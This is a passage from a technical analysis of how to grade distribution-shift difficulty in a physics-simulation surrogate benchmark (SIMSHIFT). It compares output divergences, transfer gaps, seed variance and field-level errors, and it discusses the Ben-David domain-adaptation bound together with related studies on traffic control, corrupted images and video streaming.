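| MMD, σ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

### Applying the distances to whole fields

Each simulation outputs thousands of values, so the Wasserstein distance, the energy distance and the MMD all need a rule for the distance between two complete simulations. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that kernel methods such as the MMD require someone to choose the data representation for this rule by hand, and that the result comes in units that are hard to interpret. A classifier learns its own representation, and its accuracy is easy to interpret.

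Their experiments offer some support for the classifier. One set compared papers from different research areas at a machine learning conference, with between 138 and 394 test examples per comparison. The classifier detected the difference in every trial of all five comparisons. The full version of the MMD detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, and a faster version that uses fewer pairs detected it in 24% to 97%, so the choice of MMD estimator matters as well as the bandwidth. On a set of face images with different expressions, however, three kernel-based tests, including the full version of the MMD, did at least as well as the classifier.

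The output fields first have to be put on a common scale, because different units distort a distance between outputs just as they distort one between inputs. In the forming task, stress would make up almost all of a Euclidean distance on the raw values, and plastic strain would hardly count. Dividing each field by its standard deviation in the source training data, as the nRMSE does, gives every field a comparable weight and puts the output distance on the same scale as the prediction errors. The same standard deviations have to be used at every shift level. Normalising each level by the standard deviation of its own pooled data would understate large shifts, because they increase that standard deviation.

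Two simulations may also have different numbers of mesh points in different places, so one can't subtract their values point by point. The designer can interpolate both onto a common grid, or reduce each simulation to a few quantities such as the peak stress and the average temperature. A grid retains more detail but is harder to use when the geometry changes, as it does when the number of fins varies. Summary quantities are easy to compare but miss any change that leaves them the same. Mesh points are also denser in some regions than in others, so an unweighted sum over points gives the denser regions more influence. Weighting each point by the area or volume around it removes this effect.

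With many outputs and few simulations, the estimated Wasserstein distance is above zero even for two samples from the same distribution. Splitting the source simulations at random into two groups and measuring the distance between them estimates this background value. The groups need to be the same size as the samples in the real comparison, because the background value shrinks as the samples grow.

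Distances between latent vectors, the internal representations of a trained network, can't replace distances between outputs, because training can reduce them while the simulated outputs stay unchanged. Setinek and colleagues list the Wasserstein distance and the MMD among the measures that domain adaptation methods use to bring source and target latent vectors closer together. Some of these measures also leave out part of the difference by design. Deep CORAL, one of the four methods in SIMSHIFT, compares only the covariances of the two sets of vectors. If every target output were a source output plus the same constant, a covariance comparison would give zero however large the constant was.

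## Testing the levels with trained models

The distance between source and target outputs is the same for every surrogate, but the difficulty is not, as the straight line and the log-log fit showed on the beam. To find out how hard a shift level is for the models that people train, a benchmark designer has to train some of them on the source domain and measure their errors on the target. The test has five steps:

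1. Choose the source and target domains for each level, and set aside test simulations from both.
2. Train several architectures on the source training data alone, with several seeds each.
3. Use separate source data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Target outputs must play no part in these choices.
4. Measure each model's error on the source test set and on the target test set.
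5. Report the transfer gap and the error ratio for each level, with their spread over the seeds.

If E_S and E_T are a model's average errors on the source and target test sets, the transfer gap is E_T − E_S and the error ratio is E_T / E_S.

The straight line's average error is 4.7 over thicknesses from 3 to 5 and 25.1 over thicknesses from 2 to 3, so its transfer gap is 20.4 and its error ratio is 5.3. The log-log fit makes no error in either range, which gives a gap of 0 and an undefined ratio. The ratio is unstable whenever the source error is close to zero, and the gap depends on the scale of the output, so both are worth reporting.

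The rule against using target outputs in step 3 can change the result greatly. Setinek and colleagues trained one surrogate on hot rolling with an adaptation method at seven strengths. When they used the target outputs to pick the best strength, the target nRMSE was 0.195. Three selection rules that don't use target outputs gave average target nRMSEs between 0.509 and 0.885 for the same trained models.

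### The published test across three levels

Setinek and colleagues plot PointNet's errors on hot rolling at all three levels. The target nRMSE rises from easy to medium to hard, and the error bars show one standard deviation over four seeds. In their results table, the medium value is 0.305, with a standard deviation of 0.027.

With four seeds, the standard error of that mean is about 0.014. If the hard level has a similar spread, its mean has to be about 0.04 higher for the difference to be twice its own standard error. The plotted bars would still overlap, because they separate only when the means are 0.054 apart. Overlapping bars therefore don't prove that two levels are equally hard.

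The plot shows the target error but not the source error, so readers can't calculate the transfer gap at each level from it. This is a minor problem for this task, because the source error at the medium level is only 0.035 and would have to change a lot between levels to alter their order. A bigger limitation is that the curve covers one architecture on one task. The detailed results for sheet metal forming, the motor and the heatsink are for the medium level, so they can't show whether errors rise from easy to hard.

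### Disagreement between architectures

Every task has medium-level results for several architectures. PointNet summarises all the mesh points in a single vector and gives it back to each point. GraphSAGE passes information between neighbouring points. Transolver sorts the points into groups and exchanges information between the groups. The heatsink meshes average more than four million points, which made GraphSAGE too computationally demanding, so Setinek and colleagues replaced it there with UPT and GINO, which compress the mesh into a smaller internal representation. The table gives the mean nRMSE over four seeds for models trained only on source data.

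| Task | Architecture | Source error | Target error | Transfer gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.262 | 0.237 | 10.5 |
| Hot rolling | PointNet | 0.035 | 0.305 | 0.270 | 8.7 |
| Hot rolling | Transolver | 0.027 | 0.940 | 0.913 | 34.8 |
| Sheet metal forming | GraphSAGE | 0.080 | 0.181 | 0.101 | 2.3 |
| Sheet metal forming | PointNet | 0.105 | 0.152 | 0.047 | 1.4 |
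| Sheet metal forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| Electric motor | GraphSAGE | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.074 | 1.3 |
| Electric motor | PointNet | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.079 | 1.4 |
| Electric motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | −0.002 | 1.0 |
| Heatsink | GINO | 0.318 | 0.564 | 0.246 | 1.8 |
| Heatsink | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 | 0.062 | 1.1 |
| Heatsink | Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 | 0.335 | 2.5 |
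| Heatsink | UPT | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.310 | 2.3 |

On hot rolling, the three architectures have similar source errors, but Transolver's transfer gap is more than three times either of the others. An nRMSE of 1 means the typical error equals one standard deviation of the field in the source training data, so Transolver, at 0.940, is of little practical use on this target.

Transolver has the smallest gap on forming and on the motor, so it isn't a fragile architecture in general. A designer who tested only Transolver would conclude that the medium motor shift doesn't raise the error, while one who tested GraphSAGE or PointNet would find that it raises the error by 32% or 42%. A label such as "medium" has to apply across architectures, so results from a single one can't support it.

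A small gap between source and target error isn't always a good sign. In the heatsink results, PointNet has by far the smallest gap, mainly because it already does badly on the source. It also has the lowest target error of the four models, which matters more than the gap to an engineer who needs a surrogate for the target heatsinks.

Two shifts can also rank differently by gap than by ratio. For PointNet, the heatsink shift has a larger gap than the forming shift (0.062 compared with 0.047) but a smaller ratio (1.1 compared with 1.4).

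### Variation between seeds

Models that perform similarly on source data can perform differently on target data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with different random seeds on datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts such as photographs from new camera locations and tissue slides from new hospitals. The models' performance varied much more on shifted data than on data like their training data.

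The rolling results follow the same pattern. The standard deviation of the error over the seeds rises between source and target from 0.001 to 0.035 for GraphSAGE, from 0.001 to 0.027 for PointNet and from 0.002 to 0.175 for Transolver. On forming, PointNet's target error has a standard deviation of 0.043, almost as large as its transfer gap of 0.047. The motor and the heatsink are exceptions for PointNet, whose errors vary less on the target than on the source.

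Four seeds are enough to reveal a large spread but not to measure it well, because a standard deviation estimated from four normally distributed values is uncertain by about 40%. Publishing the error of every run would let readers see whether one bad seed caused the spread. They could also find the largest transfer gap over the seeds, which is the signed divergence of Cho and colleagues.

### Disagreement between error measures

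The nRMSE averages over all output fields, which don't all respond to a shift in the same way. The table gives GraphSAGE's errors on two tasks at the medium level.

| Measure | Rolling, source | Rolling, target | Forming, source | Forming, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nRMSE | 0.025 | 0.262 | 0.080 | 0.181 |
| Deformation (mm) | 0.649 | 4.633 | 1.421 | 0.690 |
| Stress components (MPa) | 1.481 | 9.107 | 4.766 | 12.498 |
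| Plastic strain (hundredths) | 0.044 | 0.882 | 0.043 | 0.105 |
| Relative error along the centre line | 0.066 | 0.116 | 13.932 | 0.174 |
| Von Mises consistency error | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.036 |

On forming, the nRMSE and the stress error more than double, while the deformation error falls by half. PointNet and Transolver also have lower deformation errors on the target, so its deformations are probably easier to predict, despite being outside the training range. An engineer who cares about the final shape of the sheet would therefore label this shift differently from one who cares about the stresses in it.

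The relative error along the centre line, the engineering metric for forming, falls even further, from 13.932 to 0.174. It divides the error in the transverse stress by the true stress at each point. An average error of 1,393% on familiar data is not a credible measure of the surrogate's quality. Bending puts one face of the sheet in tension and the other in compression, so the true stress passes through zero somewhere along the line, and a few points near zero could dominate the average. The published formula also divides by the signed stress, so errors in compressed regions would count as negative and cancel others. Dividing by a fixed value, such as the metal's yield stress of 410 MPa, would avoid both problems.

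On rolling, the centre-line metric, which uses plastic strain, rises by a factor of only 1.8, while the absolute error in plastic strain rises twentyfold. Judging by the sample counts, the medium shift trains on thickness reductions below 0.125 and tests on reductions from 0.125 to 0.15. Larger reductions produce more plastic strain, so the same absolute error is a smaller fraction of the true value, which explains part of the difference.

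The surrogate predicts both the stress components and the von Mises stress, a single number that engineers compute from those components. The consistency error, in the last row of the table, compares the predicted von Mises stress with the value computed from the predicted components. This calculation doesn't use the true outputs, so a surrogate can be consistent but inaccurate. On rolling, the consistency error stays at 0.051 while the nRMSE rises tenfold.

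A designer should therefore choose the error measure before looking at the results, and publish the error for each field next to the average. If the levels have the same order for most fields, the labels are useful to more people. If the order depends on the field, the benchmark needs separate labels for each field or a statement of which field the labels refer to.

### A drop in nRMSE that the field errors don't match

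The same tables contain results for models trained with domain adaptation, which also receive the target inputs, but not the outputs, during training. Their nRMSE values don't seem comparable with those of the unadapted models.

The clearest case is the heatsink. With an adaptation method called DANN and one of the selection rules that use no target outputs, Transolver's source nRMSE falls from 0.225 to 0.167, a 26% drop. Its velocity error stays at 0.021 m/s, its temperature error falls from 3.507 to 3.490 K, and its pressure error falls from 204.7 to 200.9 Pa. No field improves by more than 2%, but an average of several errors can't fall by 26% unless at least one of them falls by at least that much.

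The discrepancy appears in all four tasks, and also on target data. In the rolling experiment that shifts two parameters, adaptation with DANN lowers GraphSAGE's target nRMSE from 0.268 to 0.225, but the deformation error falls by only half a percent and the errors in all the other fields rise slightly.

The drops may occur because the adapted average includes an extra entry with a value of zero, so the same total is divided by a larger count. When the field errors are about equal, the adapted nRMSE is roughly 5/6 of the unadapted one on rolling, 4/5 on forming and on the motor, and 3/4 on the heatsink. Apart from deformation, the tables list five fields for rolling, four for forming and three for the heatsink, so an extra zero would give exactly 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. The motor doesn't fit, because its table lists only two such fields, which would give 2/3. A missing field is a less likely explanation,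 because the heatsink fraction is between 0.74 and 0.75 for all four architectures, although their errors are distributed differently over the fields.

This is a guess from the published numbers. Setinek and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy, and only the evaluation code can settle it. Until someone has checked the code, the unadapted rows are safer for judging shift levels. They are also the right choice in principle, because an adapted model has already had some help with the shift.

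The discrepancy affects how much adaptation appears to help. In the rolling plot, PointNet's medium error falls from 0.305 without adaptation to 0.245 with a method called DARE-GRAM. Multiplying 0.305 by 5/6 gives 0.254, so the scaling alone could account for most of the improvement. On the heatsink, PointNet's target error falls from 0.490 without adaptation to a reported 0.365 with the best adapted model. Dividing 0.365 by 3/4 to undo the scaling gives 0.487, which is almost no improvement. Error ratios for adapted models are less affected because a factor common to source and target cancels out.

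### A hard region or a hard shift

A large target error can have two causes. The model may lack training data from the target range, or the target range may be difficult even for a model trained there. To separate them, one trains a reference model on the target range and tests it on the same target test set. Let f_S be the model trained on the source and f_T the reference model. The transfer gap then splits into two parts:

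E_T(f_S) − E_S(f_S) = [E_T(f_T) − E_S(f_S)] + [E_T(f_S) − E_T(f_T)].

The first bracket compares how hard each region is for models trained on it. The second is the extra error the shift causes because the model was trained on the wrong region.

For the beam, the reference model is a straight line through the two ends of the target range.

| Average error in deflection | Target from 2 to 3 | Target from 5 to 6 |
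|---|---|---|
| Source-trained line, on the source | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Source-trained line, on the target | 25.15 | 5.37 |
| Transfer gap | 20.41 | 0.63 |
| Reference line, on the target | 11.57 | 0.20 |
| Cost of the shift | 13.57 | 5.17 |

On the thick target, the source-trained line has 26 times the error of a reference line fitted to thick beams. Its transfer gap is still only 0.63, because thick beams are very easy to predict and the reference line's error is just 0.20. For the thin target, about a third of the transfer gap comes from thin beams being harder to predict, since even the reference line has an error of 11.57 there.

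Jeon and colleagues use a similar comparison in work on weak supervision, where a small model's predictions serve as training labels for a larger one. They define the size of a distribution shift by the small model's transfer gap. To judge the larger model, they train a copy of it on correct labels from the shifted data and use that copy's accuracy as a ceiling. Their score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the small model and the ceiling that the larger model closes. On photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, the larger model did worse than the small one on 11. The ceiling helps distinguish poor supervision from a corruption that the larger model would handle badly even with correct labels.

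A change in the source domain can also change the transfer gap. GraphSAGE's gap is 0.237 when only the thickness reduction shifts and 0.250 under the joint rolling shift of Setinek and colleagues. Slightly more than half of this increase comes from better performance on the source, where the error falls from 0.025 to 0.018. The target error rises only from 0.262 to 0.268, and this rise of 0.006 is far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.035 over the seeds in the one-parameter experiment. For GraphSAGE, there is therefore little evidence that the joint shift is harder.

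SIMSHIFT already contains the data for reference models, because it includes simulated target outputs and reserves 60% of each target domain for training. The adaptation methods use only the inputs of those simulations, but a reference model could also use the outputs.

### Training-set size and normalisation

At the medium level, the rolling source has 2,463 training simulations, and the target has about 540, calculated from the published counts and proportions. A reference model trained on the target simulations may do worse than the source model simply because it has less data, which would make the target region look harder than it is.

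One remedy is to train the source model on a random subset of 540 simulations as well. This equalises the number of simulations but not their density, because the source range of the thickness reduction is 4.6 times as wide as the target range. Another option is to train the reference model on the full parameter range, with the same total number of simulations as the source model. Setinek and colleagues have already trained models on the full ranges to examine their latent vectors. These models could serve as references if their training data leaves out the target test simulations.

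If a benchmark creates harder levels by shrinking the source domain and widening the target, the harder levels have less training data, so part of the rise in error comes from the smaller training set. The designer can avoid this by keeping the source domain fixed and moving only the target. Where that isn't possible, the designer can cut every source training set to the size of the smallest.

If the nRMSE is normalised with statistics from the source domain, its unit changes whenever the source domain changes between levels. On the beam, the deflections have a standard deviation of 7.97 for source thicknesses from 3 to 5, and of 4.31 for thicknesses from 3.5 to 5. An RMSE of 10 therefore gives an nRMSE of 1.25 with the wider source and 2.32 with the narrower one. The level with the narrower source would look almost twice as hard even if the predictions were equally wrong. Computing the statistics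 once, from a single set of simulations, and using them to score every level avoids this. The training data for each network can still be normalised in whatever way works best.

### Isolating the shift in a traffic study

Real shifts often change several things at once. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) encountered this problem in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* with a program that controls traffic lights. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator of a four-way intersection in Orem, Utah. The training traffic came from real counts of 3,978 vehicles between 7 and 8 am on 14 March 2023. Ten versions of that hour differed only in when the vehicles set off.

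The researchers then tested the program on other hours of the same day. They divided the traffic into eight groups of movements, such as left turns from one road, and measured the shift as the largest change in any group's share of the traffic. They call this the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, although that measure normally compares cumulative distributions. Throughput is the fraction of scheduled vehicles that crossed the intersection within the hour, and travel time includes any wait to enter the road.

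| Hour | Distance from training traffic | Throughput | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 0.98 | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 |

Performance gets worse as the distance grows, but the number of vehicles also differs from hour to hour. Distance alone can't explain why the travel time in one afternoon hour is twice that in the other, since the two hours have almost the same distance.

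To separate the two causes, Tonguz and Taschin made synthetic versions of the training hour. In 11 of them, they kept the number of vehicles fixed and changed the shares of the eight groups. Throughput fell as the distance grew, so changing the shares was enough to hurt performance without extra traffic. In seven others, they kept the shares fixed and varied the number of vehicles from 2,000 to 7,000. Throughput was highest at about 4,000, close to the training volume, and fell in both directions. The fall at lower volumes is especially informative because fewer vehicles should be easier to manage.

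They then tested all 91 combinations of seven distances and 13 traffic volumes from 4,000 to 7,000 vehicles. On average, increasing the distance by 0.02 reduced throughput by 3.7% and lengthened travel time by 42%. Adding 500 vehicles reduced throughput by 4.3% and lengthened travel time by 76%. Both effects are substantial, but someone reading only the first table would have attributed all of the damage to the shift in shares.

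The size of the effect per unit of distance is less certain than its direction. The description of the 91 tests gives distances from 0 to 0.6, which means steps of 0.1. But the discussion uses steps of 0.02, and an appendix gives a maximum of 0.12, so the effect per unit could be off by a factor of five. The abstract also puts the rise in travel time at about 50% instead of 42%. The study has no reference model trained on the altered traffic. Some mixes of movements may be hard for any controller to serve, so even with the volume fixed, part of the loss may come from the region.

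The same kind of control would be useful for SIMSHIFT's motor designs. They come from a search for good designs, which can make parameters vary together, so motors with an unusual value of the shifted parameter may also tend to have unusual magnets or slot shapes. Comparing only the shifted parameter's range can't rule this out. A benchmark designer could select source and target test motors with similar values of the other 14 parameters and measure the transfer gap again. If the gap shrinks a lot, those parameters were responsible for much of it.

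## Whether a larger divergence predicts a larger error

Setinek and colleagues assume that a larger divergence means a larger error when they call the PAD a stronger proxy for the expected transfer gap than parameter distance. Their own results support this link for some architectures but not for others, and the theory behind it is weaker than it looks. If the link were reliable, a benchmark designer could order the levels from the outputs alone, which takes far less work than the error test because that test needs several trained surrogates at every level.

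### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked how badly a model can do on a target domain, given its error on the source. They published a bound in *Analysis of representations for domain adaptation* (2006) and developed it further in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It covers models that sort inputs into two classes. Let H be the set of models that training could produce, and h any model in it. Then

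E_T(h) ≤ E_S(h) + ½ d + λ.

E_S(h) and E_T(h) are the fractions of source and target inputs that h misclassifies. The divergence d depends on how often two models disagree:

d = 2 sup | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |,

where the supremum runs over all pairs of models in H. It is 0 if every pair disagrees equally often on both domains, and it can't exceed 2. The PAD estimates a closely related divergence. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error over the two domains that any single model in H can reach. Call that model h*.

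The proof combines three inequalities. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so E_T(h) is at most P_T(h ≠ h*) + E_T(h*). By the definition of d, P_T(h ≠ h*) is at most P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d. On the source, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) is at most E_S(h) + E_S(h*). Together they give the bound, because E_S(h*) + E_T(h*) = λ.

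### A higher ceiling with a lower error

Suppose an engineer only wants to know whether a beam deflects by more than 20, which it does when its thickness is below 3.68. Let H contain every rule of the form "thickness below c", and suppose that training on source thicknesses from 3 to 5 gives c = 3.5. This rule misclassifies beams with thicknesses between 3.5 and 3.68, which are 9.2% of the source. The correct rule, c = 3.68, is in H and makes no mistakes on any domain, so λ is 0.

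| Target thickness | Divergence d | Ceiling on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1.0 | 59.2% | 18.4% |
| 4.5 to 6.5 | 1.5 | 84.2% | 0% |

The thicker target has the larger divergence and the higher ceiling on error, but the rule makes no mistakes there. A ceiling limits only the worst case, so a designer can't use two ceilings to determine which of two errors is larger.

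The ceiling is useless when the domains don't overlap. For a target from 2 to 3, the rules with c = 2 and c = 3 disagree on every target beam and on no source beam. The divergence is therefore 2 and the ceiling is above 100%, although the trained rule again makes no mistakes. All the shift levels in SIMSHIFT use separate parameter ranges, so the ceiling is useless at every level if the models in H can distinguish the target's range from the source's.

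The joint term λ can also matter more than the divergence. Suppose the target beams have the same thicknesses as the source beams but carry twice the load, and nobody recorded the load. The divergence between the two thickness distributions is 0, but the correct threshold for the target is now 4.64. No single threshold suits both domains, and λ is 47.9%. A rule that is perfect on the source misclassifies 47.9% of the target.

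Measuring λ requires the correct target outputs. A benchmark designer has these and can roughly estimate λ by training one model on both domains. In SIMSHIFT, the input parameters completely determine each simulation, so a hidden change of load can't occur, and a flexible enough network could in principle fit both domains. But the unadapted heatsink models have errors between 0.225 and 0.428 even on the source domain, so λ may not be small there.

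### From classes to output fields

The divergence in the theorem compares the inputs of the two domains. Setinek and colleagues compare the outputs, and their surrogates predict continuous fields instead of classes. The proof still works for the mean absolute error, but d/2 then becomes the largest change, from source to target, in the average difference between two models' predictions. This quantity can be infinite, as it is when the models can be straight lines of any slope. A domain classifier doesn't estimate it.

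If we put SIMSHIFT's numbers for Transolver on hot rolling into the original formula, the source nRMSE of 0.027 plus half the PAD of 1.765 gives 0.910, which is below the measured target error of 0.940. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sum omits λ and nRMSE is not an error rate. But it shows that adding half the PAD to a surrogate's source error doesn't give a reliable upper limit on its target error.

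In one sentence of their appendix, Setinek and colleagues justify the PAD by saying that it can bound a divergence that in turn limits the largest transfer error, and they cite three later papers for the details. This is a fair reason to report a PAD, which they present as a proxy rather than a guarantee. Measuring outputs is also sensible for this benchmark, because a good classifier could separate the inputs perfectly at all three levels. Even within the theory, though, a trained classifier usually separates the domains less well than the best possible one, so a PAD computed from its test error tends to be lower than the true divergence, and the resulting limit on transfer error may be too low.

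The theorem also holds for latent vectors in place of inputs, and adaptation methods that push source and target latent vectors together are based on this. But the error can be large even when the divergence between latent vectors is small. Suppose the source thicknesses are spread evenly from 3 to 5 and the target thicknesses from 5 to 7, and a network turns each thickness t into the latent value |t − 5|. The latent values of both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the divergence is 0. A surrogate that predicts every source deflection exactly from these values gives a beam of thickness 6 the deflection of a beam of thickness 4, which is 15.6 instead of 4.6. Its average error on the target is 12.9, while the average target deflection is 4.9. Discarding the information that distinguished the two domains removed the divergence but increased the joint term.

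Something similar may have happened to some of the adapted rolling models. DANN trains a network to make source and target latent vectors hard to tell apart. With DANN and a selection rule called DEV, which estimates the target error without target outputs, PointNet has a source nRMSE of 0.030 and a target nRMSE of 1.448, up from 0.305 without adaptation. The error in plastic strain also rises almost sixfold, so the nRMSE's scaling doesn't explain the increase. Setinek and colleagues don't report how close the source and target latent vectors were, so these results can't confirm the explanation.

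### PAD and transfer gaps in the four tasks

Based on their adapted models, Setinek and colleagues state that higher PAD values at the medium level correspond to larger gaps between source and target error. For the adapted model with the lowest target error in each task, the gaps are 0.179 for rolling, 0.050 for the heatsink, 0.002 for forming and −0.001 for the motor. These gaps fit the statement, but they come from three different architectures: GraphSAGE for rolling, PointNet for the heatsink, and Transolver for forming and the motor.

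A fairer test follows one architecture through all the tasks. The table does this with the unadapted models.

| Task, medium level | PAD | Transolver's gap | PointNet's gap | GraphSAGE's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatsink | 1.767 | 0.335 | 0.062 | not trained |
| Hot rolling | 1.765 | 0.913 | 0.270 | 0.237 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.929 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Electric motor | 0.314 | −0.002 | 0.079 | 0.074 |

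Transolver's gaps broadly follow the PAD. They are large in the two tasks with a high PAD and close to zero in the other two. GraphSAGE's three gaps also follow the PAD. PointNet's do not, since its gap is larger on the motor, the task with by far the lowest PAD, than on forming or the heatsink.

The rolling and heatsink shifts have almost the same PAD, but the gap is much larger on rolling. Transolver's gap is 2.7 times as large on rolling as on the heatsink, and PointNet's is 4.4 times as large. Both differences are more than six times their standard error over the seeds.

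Without that pair, five pairs of tasks remain. Transolver's gaps have the same order as the PAD in all five, but a random ordering of the four tasks would do as well with probability 1/12. PointNet's gaps agree with the PAD in three pairs. The two disagreements are small, at 1.4 and 1.1 standard errors, so new training runs could reverse them. It is harder to dismiss the fact that PointNet's gap is no larger for the heatsink than for the motor, even though the heatsink's PAD is more than five times as large.

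The mismatch may arise partly because the PAD and the nRMSE combine the output fields differently. A domain classifier can separate two domains using a single field that changes clearly, while the nRMSE averages over all the fields. On the heatsink, PointNet's velocity error is 0.041 m/s on both domains and its temperature error rises only from 11.9 to 12.9 K, but its pressure error rises from 187 to 1,294 Pa. If the classifier relied mainly on pressure, it could give a high PAD for a shift that leaves the other two errors almost unchanged. Computing a PAD for each field would test this explanation.

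Errors are only loosely comparable between datasets. The same nRMSE is a larger physical error in a dataset whose outputs vary more, and the number and type of fields also differ. PointNet's source error is 0.428 on the heatsink and 0.035 on rolling, so a rise of 0.062 is minor on the heatsink but would nearly triple the error on rolling. Error ratios avoid some of these problems, but a larger divergence still doesn't predict a larger ratio for PointNet. Its ratio on the heatsink is 1.1, the lowest of the four, although the heatsink has the highest PAD.

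Comparing levels within one task avoids most of these difficulties, but only PointNet on the rolling task has published errors at all three levels. Those errors have the same order as the PAD values, which would happen by chance one time in six. The medium and hard levels have almost the same PAD, so it doesn't usefully predict the increase in error between them.

A fairly small number of additional runs could settle the question. The benchmark has 1,508 models, 52 of them trained without adaptation. Training counterparts of those 52 at the easy and hard levels would take 104 runs, about 7% of the benchmark's total, and the rolling plot already covers eight of those runs. Each architecture would then have gaps at three levels in every task it was trained on, so anyone could check their order within each task.

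### Corrupted photographs

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied many more shifts in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10C, which contains copies of test photographs with artificial corruptions such as reduced contrast. The full CIFAR-10C set has 19 types of corruption at five strengths, with 10,000 images for each combination. For 14 of the types, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against the distance between the training images and the corrupted images.

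They measured the distances between features, the internal vectors from which the network chooses a class. One measure was the MMD. The other was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. Some corrupted sets at almost the same distance had very different accuracies:

| Measure | Distances of two corrupted sets | Accuracy on the two sets |
|---|---|---|
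| Fréchet distance | 223.36 and 224.04 | 61.06% and 46.99% |
| MMD | 87.63 and 88.35 | 66.53% and 47.73% |

The researchers chose these pairs to make their point, and a measure can have such exceptions and still track accuracy fairly well overall. But the pairs do rule out using either distance to order two shifts that are close together, such as SIMSHIFT's medium and hard rolling levels.

Xie and colleagues propose a different score, based on how far apart the classes lie in the shifted data. They group the shifted images by the class that the network predicts, and find the mean feature vector of each group. With m_j images in group j, a group mean of μ_j, an overall mean of μ and k classes, the score is

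S = log [ Σ m_j ‖μ − μ_j‖² / (k − 1) ].

It needs neither training data nor correct labels. The idea is that a corruption can move all the features a long way without mixing the classes, so the network may still classify the images correctly. A smaller movement that pushes two classes together can cause more errors.

On CIFAR-10C, a straight-line fit to this score explains 97.2% of the variance in the network's error. A distance called ProjNorm does almost as well, at 94.7%, so some distances can predict error well. ProjNorm is the distance between the network's parameters after fine-tuning on the training data and its parameters after fine-tuning on the shifted data. It therefore depends on how the network responds to the shifted data, while the Fréchet distance and the MMD change with any movement of the features, even movement that doesn't affect the predicted class.

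The study is limited as evidence about surrogates. A surrogate has no classes to separate, so the score doesn't apply directly. The experiment also compares features, while SIMSHIFT's PAD compares true outputs. In CIFAR-10C, the true outputs are class labels, and each corrupted set contains the ten classes in equal numbers. A divergence between labels would therefore be zero for every corruption, even though accuracy ranges from 47% to 67% in the table alone. Stress and temperature fields contain far more information than a class label, but an output divergence still can't detect a change that makes the same outputs harder to predict.

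### Simulated video streams

Distance and error did rise together in *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022), which studied simulators for video streaming. A streaming algorithm chooses the quality of each short piece of video before the player downloads it. The goal was to use sessions recorded with one algorithm, the source, to predict what would have happened with another, the target. The data were more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a research service that assigns its users to algorithms at random.

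They tested three target algorithms, each with recordings from four source algorithms, for a total of 12 pairs. For each pair, they predicted the distribution of buffer levels (the amount of downloaded video waiting to play) and measured the prediction error as the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions. They measured difficulty as the average difference between the bitrates that the source and target algorithms chose.

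With two standard simulators, the pairs of algorithms fell into two clear clusters. In about 30% of the pairs, which the researchers call easy, the algorithms chose similar bitrates and the error was below 0.15. In the others, which they call hard, both the bitrate differences and the errors were larger. Their own simulator, CausalSim, was more stable as the bitrate difference grew. Its average error over all pairs was 53% lower than one standard simulator's and 61% lower than the other's.

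The distance predicts error here because it measures the change that makes the standard simulators inaccurate. These simulators are built on the assumption that a user's download speed would have been the same under the target algorithm. But the speed depends partly on the chosen bitrate, so the assumption becomes less accurate as the target's bitrates get further from the source's. CausalSim does not rely on this assumption and estimates the underlying network conditions instead, so the same distance predicts its error less well.

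The agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate confirmations would be. With two clusters, it comes mostly from one contrast between similar and dissimilar algorithms. The researchers drew those clusters using the errors as well as the distances. They also took the target's bitrates from one of the standard simulators, so the difficulty measure partly depends on a model under test. The distance is between actions, which are inputs to the simulation, so the result doesn't show that output distances would work as well.

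### Features that the model uses

A target distribution can be labeled as new even when most of its cases resemble the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examines whether nominally shifted test data in materials science lie inside the region that the training data cover.

Suppose the beam's load F varies from 1 to 8 in both domains, while its thickness t varies from 3 to 5 in the source and from 5 to 6 in the target. A domain classifier given the thickness separates the two domains perfectly. But the deflection depends only on F/t³, and 95% of the target beams have a value of F/t³ inside the source range, so a network that takes this ratio as its input has to extrapolate for only the other 5%.

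For a trained surrogate, a designer can measure how far each target latent vector lies from the nearest source training vector, and compare this with the same distance for source test simulations. If most target simulations are as close as the source ones, the surrogate is working largely in a region covered by its training data. This check can't replace the error test, because the network that turned thickness into |t − 5| would pass it easily despite its large errors on the target.

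### When divergence is informative

The straight-line model of the beam shows how far we can trust an output distance under good conditions. The table uses a source range of 3 to 5 and six target ranges of equal width.

| Target thickness | Wasserstein distance from source | Straight line's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 | 31.1 | 8.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 176.7 | 139.3 |
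| 5 to 5.5 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 5.5 to 6 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 |

Within each direction, ranges farther from the source have larger errors. This does not hold across directions. The range 6–6.5 is less than half as far from the source as 2.5–3, but its error is larger. Even within one direction, distance predicts the size of the error poorly. From 5.5–6 to 6–6.5, the distance grows by 9% and the error by 75%.

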